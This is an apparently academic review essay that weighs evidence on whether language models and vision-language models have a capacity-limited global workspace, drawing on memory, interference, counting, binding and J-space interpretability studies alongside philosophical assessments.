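Newer models do much better. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten, including N-back up to 3-back. They all repeated 20 digits, while people managed 6.88 on average. Asking the models to imitate people with limited memory made little consistent difference. Their scores became more human-like when they had to answer from at most four short notes, a limit in line with the usual estimate of human capacity.

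Studies disagree about how well models can reverse a list of digits. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated digits almost perfectly but did far worse when they had to reverse them. The models that Wang and colleagues tested did almost perfectly on both tasks, so reversing digits is not a general weakness of current models. The two studies may have used different list lengths, or differed in whether models could write out their reasoning first.

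### Old values that intrude on the latest one

Someone who has changed their phone number may keep giving out the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it by giving them a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape". The models then had to report the latest value in each category. The longest stream had 400 updates per category, or 18,400 in total.

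Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. It fell more slowly in larger models, but the length of a model's context window made no significant difference. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, the models gave much older values and eventually words that had never appeared. Older values also interfere with people's recall, but their accuracy levels off after a certain number of updates.

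Attention dispersion could produce a decline of this shape. Suppose the latest value has an attention score 4 higher than each of its rivals. Softmax then gives it 85% of the weight with 10 rivals, 52% with 50 and 18% with 250, so each fivefold increase in rivals lowers its share by about 33 percentage points. But Wang and Sun did not examine the models' internals, and the N-back results show that a model can attend to the right item and still fail to use it correctly.

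One proposal is that models have a single limited capacity for resisting interference. The best evidence offered for this is an experiment that gave models a fixed-length stream of values for 46 categories and changed only how many categories they had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Each category had the same number of old values in both cases, so those values alone cannot explain the difference.

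This looks like competition for a shared resource, but the prompt named the relevant categories before the stream began, so with only two to follow, the model could have marked the relevant entries as it read them. Naming the categories only at the end would test this explanation. Wang and Sun saw similar declines when they added categories or made the values longer, but several mechanisms could produce these declines.

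The limit was much sharper when the updates came in a strict order instead of a random one. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then fell abruptly to almost zero, which is closer to what a fixed capacity would predict. However, the threshold was a number of rival values rather than of items the model had to retain, and it was higher in larger models.

Telling a model to forget all earlier values of a category barely helped, although people do benefit from being told to forget. The model's errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. These models therefore did poorly on the test for control by current goals. Adding a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the values so far worked better. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

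de Langis (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reaches a related conclusion from other tests. Most of the models exceeded normal human scores for working memory, but they may be worse at inhibiting automatic responses and adapting when information changes.

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so their scores do not describe current models, but a later study suggests that interference runs in the same direction in many models. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models and found that in every one, old information disrupted memory for new information more than new information disrupted memory for old. They describe this as the opposite of the human pattern.

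### Counting objects and keeping their features together

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a system has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, a challenge psychologists call the binding problem. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) used this problem to explain why the vision-language models of that time could describe complex pictures but failed at counting and simple visual analogies. A system can avoid confusing objects that share a set of features by processing them one at a time. Campbell and colleagues compared the models' mistakes with those people make when their visual system has time for only one rapid pass.

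On this account, binding errors occur because objects share features, and processing the objects serially prevents them. A small workspace could provide that serial processing, but the errors are not evidence that a model has one. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a more specific cause. Vision-language models keep objects apart with internal labels based on position in the image, and binding errors occur when this labelling fails. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in performance when objects are crowded together or share features, but the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025.

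The best models have become much better at counting. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots a model could count with at least 80% accuracy when it answered directly. The limit was 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People usually recognise about four objects at a glance and have to count larger groups.

In the study, models also had to mark each object before giving a total. Qwen3-VL-8B's total matched its number of marks 95% of the time, but for every 100 objects it missed 47 and placed 45 marks where there was no object. It could count its own marks, so its main difficulty was locating the objects. A store that holds only six items would not explain these errors, because the marks stayed in the context, where the model could read them.

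Figures like 6 and 150 also depend on how researchers define the limit. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fits one accuracy level to shorter sequences and another to longer ones, one above 50% and the other below, and treats the boundary between them as the model's counting capacity. This fit gives a single number even when accuracy falls gradually, so evidence for a fixed number of places would have to come from the shape of the accuracy curve.

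### Selective access in vision-language models

Huang and Wang investigated whether a model selects one object internally before it answers, which behavioural tests cannot show. They asked about three objects in each photograph and found that the question determined which name ranked highest. They adapted the J-lens by giving the image, the text and the prompt template equal weight when averaging, because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens. They also extended the lens back into the vision encoder, which let them read individual patches of an image.

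In Qwen3-VL-8B, object names became readable towards the end of the vision encoder, faded at the start of the language part and returned more strongly in its middle layers. Selecting an object could also make its features more readable. A question about the left-hand object in one picture made "cup" more readable than "book". It also made "blue", the cup's colour, more readable across much of the band, although the question did not mention colour. This would fit the view that a workspace holds whole objects, but it is a single example.

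The researchers then tested whether later computation used the selected concept. They showed the model a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital and replaced the internal representation of "Canada" with that of "Australia". Swapping only the two name directions did not change the answer, "Ottawa". Swapping a set of 25 directions per country, which could include related words such as "maple", changed it to "Canberra". They also asked seven questions about each country, including its continent and currency. Swapping the larger sets changed most answers to those for the other country, but worked less reliably for international calling codes. One change affected many uses of the concept, as the theory requires for broadcast.

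A second pair of tests measured how much the answers depended on the country component. In one, Huang and Wang replaced it with the component the model produced for a plain grey image, to see if the answer became wrong. In the other, they inserted the original component while the model processed the grey image, to see if the right answer returned. With 35 directions, inserting the component recovered about 85% of the capitals, but only 15% of cases passed both tests.

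In most cases, the component was enough to produce the answer, but the model could also produce it without the component. Either the information took another route or it lay partly in directions that the researchers did not replace. Across nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, larger models depended on the component less. This is evidence against the idea that the selected directions form a bottleneck.

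Across the nine models, selection by question appeared in all three families, but Gemma's language layers did not divide into distinct bands as Qwen's and DeepSeek's did. A model apparently does not need a sharply separated group of layers to select contents according to the question.

In the training experiment, objects became readable before the model could reliably select between them. Huang and Wang trained only the small network connecting an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. The language model itself never changed, so its capacity cannot explain the early failures to select. The connecting network probably had to learn to present objects in a form that the language model could already select from.

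The study does not measure how many objects a model can select at once, since each question asked for only one. Researchers could test this by asking about two, three or four objects together and checking whether each becomes less readable as the number grows. The study's main interventions changed every layer of the language part, so they do not show that the concept becomes available to other processes in the middle layers specifically. Huang and Wang acknowledge that they have not identified a broadcast mechanism.

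They also cite a 2025 study in which readouts from the vision encoder did better than the full model's answers on the same tasks, although the relevant information was still accessible in the language part. The N-back models similarly failed to use information they had computed.

### Second tasks, fixed numbers and written notes

In people, a second decision has to wait for the first, but language models can work on several tasks in parallel. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn different tasks from examples in the prompt and perform them during a single inference call. They also found that larger models can handle more tasks at once. The results appear together in the output probabilities, although the software can sample only one token at a time.

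This is strong evidence that transformers don't have to process tasks one at a time. It does not rule out interference in harder cases, such as when Sonnet 4.5 had to do a sum silently while thinking about a concept. None of these experiments varied the time between two tasks, so they cannot show whether one task delays the other, as it does in people.

The limits also differ in size. *Instruction Capacity* describes an earlier test in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions, or about 340. That is far more than the six unrelated words in Sonnet 4.5's J-space or the six dots that Qwen3-VL-8B could count. But these tasks measure different things, and a model can look back at an instruction in its context when it becomes relevant, without keeping all 500 active.

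One result that Huang and Wang cite is more consistent with a smaller active store. Researchers tracked how easily a model's internal states could be separated by the value of an intermediate variable. The states were easy to separate when the model computed the variable and when it later used it, but much harder to separate in between, although trained classifiers could still recover the value. The researchers interpret this as the model giving its limited capacity to whatever it is currently computing. The pattern resembles the distinction between attended and silent items in human working memory.

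Writing information into the context helps with some limits but not others. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) tested whether 17 models could maintain information that was not in their context, using tasks such as number guessing, and found little evidence that they could. A written number would remain in the context, available to later steps. Models can hold some unwritten content for a short time, as Sonnet 4.5 did with a planned rhyme, so the result applies more to keeping a choice stable over a conversation than to internal storage in general.

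Written reasoning did not solve the problem of outdated values. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reasoned in writing, and only one improved. Models could correctly write that the answer was the last value and still retrieve an older one. The models began writing only after reading the whole stream, when the old values were already in the context. Keeping a table of current values while reading might help more, if the model then answered from the table alone.

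## Whether the limits found are the limits the theory needs

Published assessments disagree about whether transformers have the limit that workspace theory describes. They mostly agree on how transformers work, but they examine different parts of the system and differ over how closely a transformer has to follow the theory.

### Verdicts on the design and on the J-space

Butlin and colleagues assessed the transformer design in 2023, three years before the J-space results, and found only a weak case for any of their four workspace indicators. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes, they concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that developers could probably use current methods to build most of the indicators they had drawn from theories of consciousness.

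Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, rated AI systems on six markers of a workspace. Their capacity marker has three parts. Only a set number of items can enter in each cycle. An item that enters has to keep others from having comparable influence. An overloaded system has to choose what to keep by some policy, such as relevance to its goal, instead of getting worse arbitrarily. They rated GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek "Weak" on this marker, both as bare models and as products with tools and memory. The bare models got a slightly higher rating, "Partial", on selection. Tait and colleagues based these ratings on what is publicly known about the transformer design and did not measure what any model's activations contain.

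Izak Tait's *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, written after Anthropic published its findings, argues that the J-space is a working memory. According to Tait, a workspace needs sub-units that work in parallel and compete to submit packets of information, and it must select one packet at a time and send it back to the sub-units. But transformer layers only pass information forward. Nanda also calls the J-space a working memory, but takes no firm position on whether it is a workspace.

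Whether a limited store counts as a workspace depends on whether contents compete to enter it and whether many processes use the ones that get in. Calling the store a working memory does little to settle this, because a working memory can also have limited capacity, and workspace theorists hold that the items a person attends to in working memory are in the workspace.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) find that transformers, judged by their design alone, have no real competition for a limited resource and no bottleneck that forces a selection. But they treat the J-space as a partial answer, because it suggests that a network without feedback loops can still have capacity-limited competition. They also describe the J-space's response to ambiguous input as ignition-like, though Gurnee and colleagues are less confident about their own result.

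In the external commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin and three co-authors separate three claims about the J-space. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that the stream has every feature of a workspace, including modules and a bottleneck. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They do not object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace", but they think readers can easily take it to mean more than the experiments establish.

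One of Anthropic's arguments for a capacity limit is weak. Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space is limited in the relevant sense because it accounts for only a small fraction of the variance in activations. But that fraction doesn't determine how many contents the J-space holds, since a tenth of the variance could consist of five strong contents or hundreds of faint ones. Their count of active directions and their experiments with word lists are much better evidence of a limit.

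### One stage or many

Workspace theory has one stage, so speech, memory and planning all receive the same content. A transformer instead makes many small selections in different heads, layers and positions. Qwen3-8B computes 1,152 sets of attention shares for each token, and if the largest share in each set went to different content, more than a thousand contents could get through. Together, these selections would act as one narrow stage only if they tended to pick out the same content.

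This objection is not decisive, because a workspace can be spread out if its parts converge on the same content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Baars and two co-authors, who argue that the brain's workspace cannot belong to a single anatomical hub and that many networks must implement it together.

Suppose ten processes each choose between two equally strong contents. If they choose independently, all ten will agree in only about one trial in 500 (2 × ½¹⁰), whereas they will agree every time if they all read from one stage. Agreement is evidence of a shared stage only when the contents are evenly matched, because ten independent processes would also agree if one content were much stronger.

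There is some evidence of unity within the J-space. Butlin and his co-authors point out that earlier contents shape later ones. When the model silently works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 17, then 21, 42 and 49. They also cite the attention heads that relay J-space contents. Gurnee and colleagues found these heads mostly in the first half of the workspace band. Swapping "France" for "China" changed answers about several topics, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers made the swap themselves. It shows that many processes can use the same content, but not that they would have settled on the same content without help.

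Chandaria and colleagues also cite a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that the middle layers of several kinds of model hold information that no single part carries alone. Disabling the most interdependent components in these layers did disproportionate damage. This suggests that the middle layers work together closely, but a closely connected system could still let many contents through.

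Other results count against a single stage. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, different layers held different words at the same position. Each position also has its own contents, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as belonging to a token position. While a model reads a prompt, it processes many positions in parallel, and later ones cannot affect earlier ones. The case for a single current stage is stronger when the model is writing, because it then processes one new position at a time.

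Testing for shared capacity would be more direct than searching for shared components. Suppose a model with no other task can keep either six unrelated words available or three intermediate results from separate calculations. It should manage all nine together if words and numbers have separate stages, but lose some of each if they share one. Gurnee and colleagues found interference between a silent sum and an unrelated concept, which hints at a shared limit, but they found none between two concepts.

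Researchers would also benefit from a known example of two stages. Dehaene and Naccache suggest partitioning a model to see whether it could host two J-spaces that occasionally disagree, as the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient can. If it could, researchers could run the same tests on the partitioned model and an ordinary one.

### Routes around the store

In the external commentary, Nanda describes how a model recalls facts about a person. When the text contains "Michael Jordan", the model's MLPs look up his sport, his city and much else at the "Jordan" position, before the text shows which fact is needed. If the text later says "plays the sport of", attention retrieves "basketball" from that position. Storing "basketball" there does not require displacing "Chicago", which attention can still retrieve for a later question.

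Workspace theory does not require contents that lose the competition to disappear, so a transformer's continued access to earlier tokens does not by itself rule out a bottleneck. People remember many facts that are not currently in the workspace, and recalling one brings it in. Gurnee and colleagues compare a transformer's access to earlier tokens with theories of working memory in which the brain holds an item through temporary changes in its synapses, without sustained activity, until a cue reactivates it. If the comparison is right, the key-value cache is storage, and it becomes a bypass only when a content goes from the cache to reasoning or report without entering the supposed workspace.

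The capacity marker that Tait and colleagues use is compatible with this. Excluded contents must not have *comparable* influence, so they can have some.

By that standard, the J-space is a partial bottleneck, because the rest of a concept's representation influenced two-step answers mostly through it. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model represents facts about the person or thing under discussion in one format and facts about those mentioned earlier in another. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions about those facts, so information can evidently be in the network without being reportable.

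However, Huang and Wang found that a vision-language model could often name a country's capital without the directions they had replaced. The model might have truly bypassed the store, or the directions might have covered only part of it. Butlin and colleagues warn that the J-space may likewise cover only part of the hypothetical workspace it approximates, which they call the "W-space". A concept could then seem to bypass the J-space while passing through a part of the W-space that the lens misses.

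Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people and animals learn that one stimulus predicts another after a delay. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a version with words in which, for example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a variable number of unrelated words in between. Attention can read "violin" directly from any distance, so the length of the gap should not matter much if the cache is a good bypass. The experiment is unfinished, but in preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired the prediction across longer gaps and not when the two words were adjacent.

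If this holds up, it will be good evidence that the model needs the J-space even where it could use the cache instead. But longer gaps may also make the task harder, and almost any damage to a network affects hard tasks first. A fair comparison would need an adjacent-word task that the undamaged model gets wrong as often as the long-gap task.

Researchers could measure the bypass more generally by keeping one concept out of the candidate store, leaving it in the cache and asking several questions that require it. The block would have to cover every later layer and position in the workspace band, since attention might otherwise bring the concept back in. The store would be a bottleneck for that concept if nearly all the answers were wrong, but one route among several if half were still correct.

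### Competition without separate modules

The capacity condition can't be tested without identifying the specialist modules, because Butlin and colleagues compare the workspace's capacity with the combined capacity of the modules that feed it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors. Butlin and colleagues suggest that it may instead have many circuits, which vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they are connected to one another. If so, it is unclear what broadcasting to all the modules would mean.

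Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat modules as more fundamental than a small workspace. They would accept a workspace of any size, but they have no strong intuition that a conscious system would stay conscious if it lost its parallel modules.

Still, contents can compete without coming from separate modules. Mental arithmetic and a thought about oranges could interfere with each other even if overlapping sets of neurons produced both. The brain's modules may also not be fixed. Juliani and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review, hold that activity across several brain regions determines what counts as a module at a given time. In this sense, a transformer could have temporary modules made up of whichever components are working together on a task.

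This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory's explanation less useful. Specialists need a workspace because each has information that the others lack. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to a stream that all later layers can read, so there is less need for a separate workspace. Even in the models He and Wu designed around a workspace, the modules barely used its broadcasts when one module could read all the facts.

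The best example of a specialist in Sonnet 4.5 is the process that tracks line length, whose count enters the J-space only on demand. Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar case, the information that the next word should be an adjective. Testing a few pairs like this would be more informative than arguing further about whether transformers have modules. Researchers could ask the model for both results at once. If each were harder to read than when requested alone, two fairly separate processes would be competing for the same store. If both appeared at full strength, their results would be entering it independently.

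Models that take images are more clearly divided into modules, because their vision encoders are separate networks. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers remarks that a lower-dimensional space connecting such modules looks a lot like a global workspace. But in many of these models, the encoder sends information to the language part and receives nothing back. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that adding a single one-way module would not disqualify a system, but they require a broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules. One-way encoders could compete to put information into a workspace, but they would not receive its broadcasts.

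### Whether the condition rules anything out

A softmax over two positions has a fixed total, so one position can gain weight only if the other loses it. A car park also has limited capacity, and drivers compete for its spaces. If things this simple meet the condition, we learn very little from finding that a transformer meets it too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this worry that applies to the whole theory, which they call the small model objection. Two sensory neurons that respond to different inputs could feed a third neuron, which controls what enters the "workspace", and a fourth could process whatever gets in. The fourth would send its output back to the sensory neurons and on to a fifth, which moves a robotic limb. These five neurons would come close to meeting all of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions, including competition for entry.

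They reply that the same problem affects most theories that define consciousness by what a system does, since simple theories tend to have simple examples. They also consider adding a requirement that tiny networks would fail, such as being able to think. The added requirement may help a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't make the capacity condition harder to meet.

Tait and colleagues try to do that with a marker that excludes limits from other causes, such as queues, timeouts and truncated text. It also excludes cases where newer items merely push out older ones. They require an explicit policy for what enters the workspace. The table shows their capacity ratings for five agent designs inspired by workspace theory, compared with ordinary models.

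| System | How it limits what enters | Capacity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer base models | No explicit limit | Weak |
| Sibyl | Compresses information, with no set number of items | Weak |
| MindOS | Has a working memory, with no stated size | Partial |
| MAGUS | Keeps a set number of candidates during a search | Strong |
| CogniPair | Selects the most salient module in each cycle | Strong |
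| Agent proposed by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Selects a limited set of representations | Strong |

The marker does distinguish some systems from others, but an explicit limit can be as easy to implement as a softmax. MAGUS gets its rating largely because a search setting fixes how many candidates it keeps. Such settings are common in search programs, and a programmer could add one to almost any agent in a few lines of code.

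The requirement for an overload policy is harder to meet. Sonnet 4.5 kept roughly the most recent few unrelated words, which Tait and colleagues would not count as selection. A new category displaced the old one, which looks more like selection by topic and is closer to what the marker requires, unless the model was only predicting the next item.

To separate relevance from recency, researchers could tell a model in advance that it will need five particular words from a list of 80 and scatter those words through the list. A store that selects by relevance should keep the five and admit fewer of the other 75. Researchers could also take the same measurements on a network with random weights, which would be a useful comparison because it has the same softmax and width. If the untrained network also passes a test, that test is measuring the architecture rather than anything the model has learned.

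### Limits that nobody designed

If an explicit policy has to be a written rule, the J-space fails the requirement however it behaves, because nobody wrote a rule that restricts it to a few dozen directions. The brain fails for the same reason. In the 1998 neuronal simulation, for instance, the limit resulted from dense connections between workspace neurons rather than from a written rule.

The opposite requirement, that a workspace must come from training, is no more convincing. VanRullen and Kanai include a form of training in their conditions, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a machine could assemble an exact duplicate of a person from inanimate parts. The duplicate's brain would never have learned anything, but it would work just like the original. Similarly, if two systems behave the same way under every load, how their limits arose should not matter.

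Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space is more interesting because nobody imposed it, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may arrive at the same solution to the problem of flexible processing. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model, before any assistant training, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. They do not know how early in pretraining it appears or how it varies with model size.

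Nanda suggests why a shared format would develop. Many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, so a single direction for it is useful to all of them, much as a standard interface is useful to programmers. This explains why a model would represent a concept in a format many circuits can read, but not why only a few concepts would be active at a time.

The small number might not be a limit. Gurnee and colleagues call their count of 25 the J-space's "occupancy", which is a better word than "capacity" because the count measures how many concepts are active, not how many could be. A model may keep few concepts active because most sentences concern only a few things. The list experiment did give the model more words than it kept, but the task didn't require it to keep the rest. The evidence for a limit is stronger in people, who still do two tasks one at a time when experimenters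 pay them to combine them.

Further training could help show whether a measured limit reflects a model's habits or its capacity. Researchers could reward the model for using many unrelated contents at once, without writing them down, and then measure how many it kept available. If the number rose from six to 30 and the model used each one as well as before, the original limit would have reflected a habit. If each added content still weakened the others after long training, the model would have a real capacity limit, even though nobody designed it.

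Comparing models of different widths could then help identify the cause. When features overlap at random, doubling the stream's width doubles the number of features a simple readout can recover. A limit that grew in proportion to width would point to interference in the stream, while one that stayed near six would suggest that the model had learned to select.
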